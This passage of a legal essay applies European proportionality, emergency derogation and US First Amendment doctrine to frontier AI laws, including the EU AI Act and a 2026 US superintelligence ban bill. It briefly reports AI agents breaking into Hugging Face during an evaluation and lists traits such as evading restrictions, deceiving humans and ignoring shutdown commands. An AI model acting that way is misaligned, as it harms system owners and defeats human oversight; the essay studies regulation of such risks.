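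3. Suitability: the limit must help to achieve that aim.
4. Necessity: no measure that restricts the right less would achieve the aim about as well.
5. Balance: the damage to the right must not be excessive compared with the good that the limit does.

The Charter also protects the "essence" of each right, which the state may not destroy for any purpose. In *Schrems* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications would violate the essence of the right to private life. The European Court of Human Rights uses similar steps to decide whether a limit is "necessary in a democratic society".

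A measure that fails any step is unlawful, however well it does on the others. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's calls and locations for at least six months so that police could investigate serious crime. The judges accepted the aim and agreed that the records would help, but ruled that the directive went too far because it covered practically the whole population of Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and put too few limits on who could see the data. A useful, well-meant AI law could fail for the same reason.

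The necessity test requires a government to choose the least restrictive of the measures that would achieve its aim equally well. A voluntary code restricts developers less than a licence does, but if careless developers would ignore the code, it would be less effective and the licence may still be necessary.

### Suspending rights in an emergency

Derogation is the suspension of rights in an emergency. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that binds more than 170 states, permits it only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially proclaim the emergency and tell the other parties to the treaty which rights it has suspended and why. Its measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, and they may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Some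 rights cannot be suspended, including the right to life, freedom of thought, and protection from punishment for acts that were legal when committed.

These conditions would make it hard to respond to an AI emergency in secret. A government that learned of an escaped model could not lawfully suspend the protection of homes from searches while concealing the emergency. It also could not prosecute the engineers for training the model if no law forbade it at the time.

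The treaty does not require a government to wait until people have died before it acts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain began detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial, although nobody had yet carried out such an attack in Britain. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights, applying a similar clause of the European Convention, accepted that there was an emergency and reasoned that states need not wait for disaster. It still ruled against the detentions, because British suspects who might be just as dangerous had stayed free.

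Derogation also suits AGI badly because the UN's Human Rights Committee regards it as exceptional and temporary, whereas the danger from AGI could last as long as companies are able to build it. A country that wants AI rules for ten years would do better to justify them as ordinary limits on rights than to maintain a state of emergency for that long.

### Disputed odds and secret evidence

Judges are used to weighing harms of a kind that has happened before. An aviation authority that grounds an aircraft, for example, can cite past crashes. The harm feared from AGI is vast, but nobody has observed it, and informed people disagree enormously about how likely it is.

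The disagreement matters most at the last step. The expected benefit of a safety law is (p₀ − p₁) × H, where H is the size of the harm, p₀ its probability without the law and p₁ its probability with it. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people and a law would halve its probability. The law would prevent 50 million deaths in expectation if the probability without it is 10%, but only 500 if that probability is one in a million. A judge deciding whether the law's burdens are excessive would probably reach a different answer in each case, and the Charter does not specify which estimate she should accept.

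She may not be able to see the evidence either. A test showing that a model can help design a pathogen is dangerous to publish, and much of the information about unreleased models is a trade secret. In *A. and Others*, the British government had relied partly on secret material, which security-cleared lawyers could read but could not discuss with the detainees. The court accepted that arrangement only where a detainee knew enough of the allegations to answer them, and it found a violation where he had received only general assertions. A company that is refused a licence has less at stake than a man in prison, so courts might tolerate more secrecy. But if an agency told a developer only that its model was "dangerous", the developer would have no specific claim to answer.

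### Precaution and its limits

Under the precautionary principle in environmental law, which governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, arguing that governments should prohibit it now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

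One objection is that a large enough imagined harm would justify anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and counting the generations that would never be born can make the figure large enough to outweigh every right in the Charter. An official could justify closing every computer science department this way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution taken literally forbids every course of action, because each one carries some risk. For example, a surveillance system built to stop an AI catastrophe has a small chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, and one can multiply that chance by an enormous number too.

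European courts have partly answered this by requiring evidence that a danger is real before they consider how large it might be. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a manufacturer challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The court upheld the ban even though scientists disagreed about whether the drug was making human infections harder to treat. But it also held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, so a larger potential disaster does not make up for a lack of evidence. Authorities must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

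Some dangers from AI already meet a standard of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can get round restrictions and break into other people's computers, but much weaker evidence that a future system could destroy humanity. A law meant to prevent that outcome needs further argument about how AI's abilities will grow and whether defences will fail.

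A review date limits the damage from acting on a mistaken forecast, since supporters of a restriction that lapses after two years must make the case again with newer evidence. The Court of Justice took this approach in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It allowed governments to order the general retention of communications data only for a limited time, subject to independent review, and in response to a serious threat to national security that was genuine and present or foreseeable. However, legislatures often renew such powers. France extended the state of emergency it declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times, and by the time it ended in 2017 parliament had written several of its powers into ordinary law. Requiring the government to publish specific new evidence before each renewal would make it harder to renew powers out of habit.

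Governments can also prefer measures they can undo. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic has called for the world to have an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. If fears of a catastrophe prove groundless, developers can resume work after a pause, whereas a catastrophe cannot be reversed. This is a good reason to try a pause before a permanent ban, but not a decisive one. A pause can also do irreversible harm if patients die while a medical discovery is delayed, and the agency that enforces the pause may want to keep its powers.

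With these safeguards, the size of an imagined harm alone can no longer justify a restriction. The safeguards don't give a judge a threshold for how probable the harm must be, and it is hard to see how any legal rule could.

### Rights as the aim and the limit of European AI law

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, names the protection of fundamental rights among its purposes, and the officials who enforce it must respect those same rights. If the European Commission demands a developer's documents or orders a model off the market, it must comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the developer can take the Commission to court.

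The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Much like the rule in *Pfizer*, the word "foreseeable" excludes conjecture without making regulators wait for an accident. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed in August 2026.

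In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that developers can use to show that they comply. *From Bold Statements to Practice* (Center for Democracy and Rule of Law, 2024) explains that the code is voluntary, but that developers who do not sign must demonstrate compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but these threats are not a separate item on the compulsory list. The code therefore does more to address catastrophic risks than harms such as a model discriminating against millions of job applicants.

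The Act deals with that sort of harm mainly through its rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, lending and policing. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private users, including banks that score borrowers, must carry out a rights impact assessment before they first use such a system. They must identify which people the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because technical standards were not ready, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until December 2027. The rules on dangerous models have therefore come well before the assessments meant to protect individuals from ordinary uses of AI.

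The Council of Europe, which has a wider membership than the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign it that September. The Convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect about three months after five of them, including three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified. Parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights throughout their life cycle and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

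The Convention is weaker on companies than on governments. A state may apply the Convention's rules to private firms directly or take "other appropriate measures". The Center for Democracy and Rule of Law reports that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly warned that this choice could create significant loopholes, though the Center thinks the flexibility may persuade more countries to join. The loophole is serious for AGI because private firms are building it.

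*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that combines precaution with proportionality to help states carry out the Convention. A project team first answers questions about its system's purpose and setting, and the answers determine how much further scrutiny the system gets. The team then works with the people the system may affect to judge how severe the possible harms are, plans how to reduce them, and repeats the exercise as the system changes. Here, "proportionate" means that the amount of checking should match the risk. This is a sensible rule for managing a project, but a team can follow it perfectly and still build a system that fails the legal test.

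The AI Act does not cover systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Convention does not require its parties to apply it to national security. Older human rights law still governs what states do with such systems, but the safeguards in these two instruments would not apply to an AGI that an intelligence service built for its own use.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

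On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. The bill is unlikely to pass (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), but it is a real and very strong proposal. Applying the European proportionality test to it, as if a European parliament had passed it, shows where such a law is sound and where it is vulnerable.

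The bill contains three separate restrictions:

- It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic".
- It would pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, companies would after that need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

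A statute is a proper legal basis, and the compute threshold is clear enough for any developer to follow, but the precursor ban is not. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that bluffs at poker, because bluffing deceives a human. A prosecutor might never charge the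 chatbot's maker, but people facing prison should not have to rely on a prosecutor's good sense. Public support for a ban would not make the wording any clearer.

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. His best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop the leading companies, and that this is the purpose of a pause. But a pause is temporary, and under the wording Schlangen quotes, a system with a banned trait would apparently remain illegal even after the department had begun issuing charters. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of "medical breakthroughs", but a system good enough to speed up medical research may well be able to speed up AI research too.

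The aim causes no difficulty. Preventing mass death and the end of human self-government is as legitimate a purpose as a state can have.

Suitability depends partly on other countries. An American law would bind the companies that lead the field, but it could let less careful developers abroad take the lead. Some critics, including people in the technology industry, therefore oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards a worldwide ban. But President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". A measure can be suitable without solving the whole problem, so the bill probably passes this step, though its case would be stronger if China agreed to something similar.

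Necessity is harder to establish. Common Dreams reports that on the day in early September when Sanders and Casar announced their plan, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents. That bill is far milder, but it would not stop a company determined to go ahead, so it is not a real alternative. The sponsors' own plans contain a closer one. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Bernie Sanders's Senate office would have the new agency monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring commands to shut down. If inspectors can find a dangerous ability and have it removed, the law could require an inspection when a system shows precursor traits, and prohibit the system only if its developers refuse to comply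 or cannot make it safe. The law would then protect the public about as well, and hospitals and banks could keep software that finds flaws in their own computers.

The pause also has no end date, so it could last longer than necessary. A Congress that refused to fund the new department, or a president who left its posts empty, could extend the pause indefinitely without a vote on whether the danger remained. A one-year pause, renewable by a vote on published evidence, would serve the same purpose and be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

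At the last step, the case for prohibition rests on the industry's own admissions. Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledge that they are losing control, letting them make their products more advanced is irresponsible. Several employees of those companies support him. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the present path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Casar adds that no other industry is allowed to set its limits by its own tolerance for risk. If Scholz is right, almost any financial loss is acceptable. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt, would rate the danger much lower and the lost benefits higher. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI is worried about superintelligence but still wants "a more measured approach".

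The penalties also matter to proportionality, since Article 49 of the Charter forbids punishments out of proportion to the offence. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Bernie Sanders's Senate office likens the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair for someone who knowingly builds a system able to destroy humanity. But Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The comparison is weaker in those cases, because people who build nuclear weapons almost always know what they are building. A developer who tests a model and finds a banned trait would already possess an illegal system, which might discourage thorough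 testing unless the law protected those who promptly report what they find.

On this analysis, the permanent ban on superintelligence is the easiest measure to defend, because it targets the gravest danger and leaves most other AI work alone. The pause could pass the proportionality test if it had an end date. The precursor ban, as drafted, would probably fail because it is too vague and because inspection could achieve most of the same result.

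### A milder duty, and American courts

A law that made developers publish a safety plan would pass every step easily. Developers can understand it, it helps outsiders detect carelessness, and its main burdens are staff time and some loss of confidentiality, which the law can reduce by letting firms black out trade secrets. Yet it would not stop a company that described its intentions accurately from training a dangerous model. Proportionality protects people from laws that do too much, so a weak law can pass. Germany's Constitutional Court also recognises a prohibition on doing too little, under which the state violates its duty to protect life if its measures are plainly inadequate. This prohibition and the reasoning in *Öneryıldız* mean that a European government convinced that AGI could kill millions might have to do more than require publication.

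American judges would not use the five steps. They ordinarily uphold an economic regulation if it has any rational connection to a legitimate purpose, a test that a ban on building superintelligence would almost certainly pass. They demand much more of a law that restricts speech, so the outcome could depend on whether training or publishing a model counts as speech. Criminal laws must also give fair notice of what they forbid, so the phrase "could lead to" could be challenged in the United States as well.

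## Freedom of expression: whether models can be licensed, withheld or banned

A company that challenges an American AI law will usually try to show that the law restricts speech, since that raises the standard the government must meet. How far it rises depends on the kind of restriction:

- Strict scrutiny applies to content-based laws, which restrict speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would do. Few laws survive.
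- Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that have some other aim and burden speech only incidentally. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden speech much more than that interest requires. Many laws survive.
- If a law does not restrict speech at all, a rational connection to a legitimate purpose is normally enough.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) illustrate the difference with cannabis. A state would be regulating content if it banned pictures of the drug in public service announcements, but not if it banned all televised announcements after 10 p.m.

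A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before publication, instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. Whether an AI licence is a prior restraint depends on whether it covers source code, model weights, model outputs or disclosures required by law.

| Object | What a rule would restrict | Whose expression it might be | Likely level of scrutiny |
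|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | publishing the programs that train or run a model | the programmers' | intermediate if the rule targets what the code does, strict if it targets ideas |
| Model weights | releasing the trained numbers | the developer's, or nobody's | disputed, from rational connection to strict |
| Outputs | what a model may tell its users | the developer's, the user's, or nobody's | disputed, intermediate or strict |
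| Disclosures | the developer's freedom to stay silent | the developer's | from lenient review of plain commercial facts to strict |

### Source code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code or a paper describing it. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is a means of exchanging ideas about programming.

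In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein rejects the slogan "code is speech", which programmers often use to sum up these cases. He points out that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, and that the government then settled, so the opinion binds nobody. The judges had also declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein borrows an objection to *Junger* from another scholar, Orin Kerr, who observed that every object conveys information about itself. A padlock is not speech, for example, even though taking it apart is the best way to learn how it works.

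A programmer who persuades a court that code is speech may still lose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher list later cases in which the government won on similar grounds, including a prosecution for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors.

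People write, teach and argue about the algorithms that train AI models, so a ban on publishing those algorithms would very probably face First Amendment review. A narrower rule, such as a ban on distributing programs built to remove a model's safeguards, could survive under the reasoning in *Corley*.

### Model weights

The argument that most safety rules would survive First Amendment review starts from how developers make model weights. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) defended SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of frontier models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely hazardous abilities or to take precautions against their misuse. Developers could hardly take those precautions after publishing a model's weights, so the bill would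 have kept some models closed.

They argue that model weights are almost never anyone's expression, because an automated training process sets these billions of numbers and no person can read them. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive when someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience would probably understand it. Publishing weights normally meets neither condition. A law that restricts weights because they could help someone make a biological weapon therefore regulates their function, and courts have upheld such laws even for source code, which expresses far more.

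In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis replies that the grooves of a recording are unreadable too, and that music gets full protection even when it states no idea. He regards a language model as a compilation of other people's speech, shaped by the developer's choice of what to include. A model trained only on transcripts of Fox News would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Chinese government audits training data because of this effect on a model's answers. On this view, a law that limits the size or release of language models restricts pure speech and must survive strict scrutiny.

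Paradis thinks algorithms deserve less protection than model weights, because algorithms are instructions and weights are data that represent speech. Mark and Scher think weights deserve less. The Supreme Court has not ruled on which deserves more protection, so lawyers can argue either way.

Paradis is right that unreadability cannot settle the matter. But a record player reproduces a performance that musicians gave, whereas a model produces sentences that nobody composed. His point about selection is also stronger for a developer who picks texts to express an outlook than for one who gathers most of the internet. In either case, a licence based on a pathogen test would not depend on the outlook. A simple limit on model size is harder to defend this way because it would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

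Rozenshtein makes two exceptions. If somebody published weights as a protest against AI regulation, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. Restrictions on weights might also stop people from using models to express themselves, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though its object code is not speech. He answered in 2024 that most users reach models through a company's servers and never need the weights. That answer is weaker now that open-weight models have become much more popular in the United States, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

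The nearest precedent may be the dispute over design files for 3D-printed guns. *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020) recounts how the State Department ordered Cody Wilson, who had made the first such gun, to take his files off the internet. Like model weights, the files mattered mainly because a machine could act on them. A federal court in Texas declined to block the government's restrictions in 2015, and a court in Delaware later upheld a state law on similar files without deciding whether they were expressive. Neither decision would protect a rule that singled out models for the political views in their output.

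### Outputs

A rule may also target what a model tells its users. Salib and colleagues observe that developers build chatbots to say almost anything, including things that neither the developer nor the user knows or believes. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about. Salib (2024) compares the developer to a parent, since a child's remarks are not the parent's speech. Asking a question does not make the answer the user's speech either.

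They still see limits on the government's power. They agree that a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the government would fail, and that courts give some protection to tools for expression and to listeners. They expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to most safety rules. The rules could pass even if no developer knew how to comply, much as a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year is lawful even though protesters cannot burn effigies until it rains. But they accept that a regulator would violate the First Amendment by rejecting every safety certificate unread or by deliberately setting an impossibly high standard.

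Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, makes the fullest opposing case in *AI + 1A* (2026). He relies first on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it ruled that a state could not hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold infers that a government cannot avoid readers' rights by pressuring the company that supplies the text.

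Barthold also relies on the doctrine of editorial control. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. A majority of the court wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression. Barthold argues that an AI company makes comparable choices when it selects training data and decides what its model should refuse to say. When Google's image generator produced images of Black Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google for its choices, and Google changed them. Barthold admits that the passage on moderation was not strictly necessary to the court's decision, though the majority wrote it to guide lower courts.

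Salib and colleagues think the First Amendment protects a text only if some person meant to say roughly what it says. Barthold thinks it is enough that a reader wants the text, or that a person made expressive choices at some earlier stage. He cites Jackson Pollock, who did not know where each drop of paint would land. The comparison only partly holds, because Pollock looked at the canvas before he exhibited it, while nobody at an AI company reads most answers before the user does. Mark and Scher object that someone hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. But they expect courts to protect text that a person writes with a model's help, which is much of what models produce.

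The disagreement matters less for the gravest dangers than for ordinary ones. Mark and Scher warn that because safety tests examine text, a judge might regard a rule against bioweapon instructions as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The rule could still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. A ban on instructions for making a pathogen would be much easier to justify, but rules to prevent loss of control would be harder because the danger is more speculative.

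The level of scrutiny would probably decide cases about companionship, medical advice or political slant. Barthold argues that a New York bill to stop chatbots giving substantive professional advice would fail strict scrutiny because it would also suppress education and research. He would allow a ban on chatbots that falsely claim to hold a licence. Laws about the values that companies train into their models could also be challenged. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents that set out those values raises First Amendment problems.

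Barthold's deeper argument is that in a self-governing society, citizens are supposed to judge ideas for themselves. He asks readers to imagine their political opponents controlling what every chatbot says. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, also values popular sovereignty but thinks keeping it will require controls on sufficiently advanced AI, which could otherwise become the only real sovereign. Barthold dismisses the prospect of a manipulative superhuman AI as too speculative to guide the law. A court could accept his view for today's chatbots and reconsider if evidence of such manipulation appeared.

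### What courts have held since 2025

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her teenage son, who had talked with it extensively, took his own life. Judge Anne Conway refused the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She relied on a separate opinion in *Moody* by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves moderation to a language model. The parties later settled. Conway's ruling was a trial judge's preliminary decision that binds no other court, and Barrett had only raised the question. But the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina court also drew on Barrett's opinion in 2025, in cases about social media algorithms.

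The Supreme Court has applied intermediate scrutiny when national security was at stake. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market, mainly because China could collect data on tens of millions of Americans. The decision may soon matter for AI. According to Masnick (2026), the Trump administration considered limiting or banning open-weight models, amid arguments about China like those used against TikTok, and most of the industry objected. But a downloaded model can run on its user's own computer without sending anything to its developer, so the government would need a different justification, such as hidden sabotage or a dangerous ability. *Lamont* would also help an American who wanted to use a foreign model.

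A ban on training a model might need only a rational purpose, because building a machine is ordinarily conduct rather than speech. Barthold's paper suggests a counterargument. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used in bulk, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the tax, which fell on the press alone. A developer could compare a ceiling on training compute to that tax. The comparison would be persuasive if the ceiling applied only to chatbots, but much less so if it also covered models that design proteins or write software.

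### Compelled disclosures

The First Amendment limits laws that compel companies to publish information, as well as laws that suppress speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for such requirements. The most lenient, from the *Zauderer* case on lawyers' advertising, allows a law to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements in commercial speech if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial government interest and is not too burdensome. The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Courts usually apply the third test, strict scrutiny, outside commercial speech.

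Judges used to apply their most lenient test to most laws requiring factual disclosures. Whether they will still do so has been less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring notices in pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Courts have since rejected compulsory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that required social media companies to report on how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation.

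The first important AI case concerns a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers compare products, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead of the milder one and wrote that xAI might well win in the end. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

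Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. For example, a law that makes a company publish its existing safety plan should be fairly secure against legal challenge, but one that makes it declare how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe would be vulnerable, because experts disagree about that at least as much as they do about acrylamide. Barthold wants courts to apply the mildest test only to deceptive commercial speech, and to apply strict scrutiny to laws that make chatbots tell users they are not human. If they did, even some of the lightest AI rules might be struck down.

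### Secret research

The government might instead try to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading by classifying research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person has never worked for the government. Mark and Scher examine a similar system for AI and conclude that enforcing it against a researcher who wanted to publish would be a classic prior restraint.

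The standard for such an order is extremely hard to meet. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government won once in a trial court, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. Another newspaper then published the essential information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

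A paper on training methods leads less directly to disaster than a bomb design does, because somebody still has to build the model and then misuse it. Mark and Scher therefore think only hard evidence of danger could justify an order against publication. They also doubt secrecy would work, since AI researchers need far less specialised equipment than bomb makers do.

Voluntary secrecy avoids the constitutional problem. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld their results, including a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. AI companies can also withhold a method without a government order, but outsiders then cannot check whether the reason was safety or profit.

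### What an agency may do without Congress

A licensing scheme can fail in court even if it restricts no speech. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from making power companies shift away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the court held that judges must decide what a statute allows without deferring to the agency. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

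Mark and Scher find no existing agency with the power to license frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher doubt that a power to obtain materials includes a power to stop a company from publishing software, and nobody tested the question in court before the order was repealed. The present administration has achieved some of the effect of licensing without a new statute. It has done so through a framework that it has not made public, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*. State legislatures do not face these limits on federal agencies, but they must still comply with the First Amendment.

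Even if Congress supplied the authority, the agency it created might be too slow to use it. A major rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, or up to 180 for complex rules, and another review of up to 90 days. At the maximum for every stage, this would take about eight months for an ordinary rule and twelve for a complex one, not counting the time to write it. The agency would also need separate approval to collect the same information from ten or more companies. The steps Mark and Scher list for that approval add up to 208 days, before a final review of 60 more. The agency must also explain its criteria with evidence, or a court will strike them down as arbitrary.

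They urge Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. This would speed up rulemaking but give companies and citizens less opportunity to point out, during the comment period, that a test measures the wrong thing. Congress could reduce this loss by keeping full procedure for the basic criteria and letting the agency update technical details faster.

The constitutional guarantee of due process adds a smaller constraint. It gives companies no general right to sell AI models. But if a statute promises a licence to every applicant who passes certain tests, an applicant who has passed may be legally entitled to one, and the agency would then have to follow fair procedures before refusing it. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when that entitlement begins. Their publisher, which has since retitled the paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting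 point.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Vagle considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This would let lawmakers act before the courts settle the question.

The Supreme Court set out the best-known protections of this kind in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without asking, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The court overturned the conviction because the law lacked three safeguards:

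- Short delay: within a brief, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court.
- Burden on the censor: the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Prompt review: a judge must reach a final decision quickly.

Other decisions require clear criteria, so that an official cannot refuse a licence for private or political reasons. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* procedure, because the rule had nothing to do with what anyone planned to say. A judge might treat a safety test for model weights the same way, or might decide that it concerns content. A legislature that includes the *Freedman* safeguards does not have to predict which view a judge will take.

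Suppose that Congress passes a law requiring a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A small company applies, and the agency's testers find that the model gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus. A refusal could then proceed as follows:

1. The agency points to the section of the statute that names the release of weights. If it had only a general power to protect national security, a judge could end the case here.
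2. It applies a published test with a stated passing mark. A rule against models that are "harmful to society" would be too vague, and would let an official refuse a model for its politics.
3. By day 30 it must grant the licence or ask a court to uphold a refusal. It chooses the court and gives the company written reasons. The weights stay private in the meantime.
4. In court the agency must prove the danger. The judge and a security-cleared lawyer for the company see the full test results, and the company learns enough about the failure to dispute it or repair the model.
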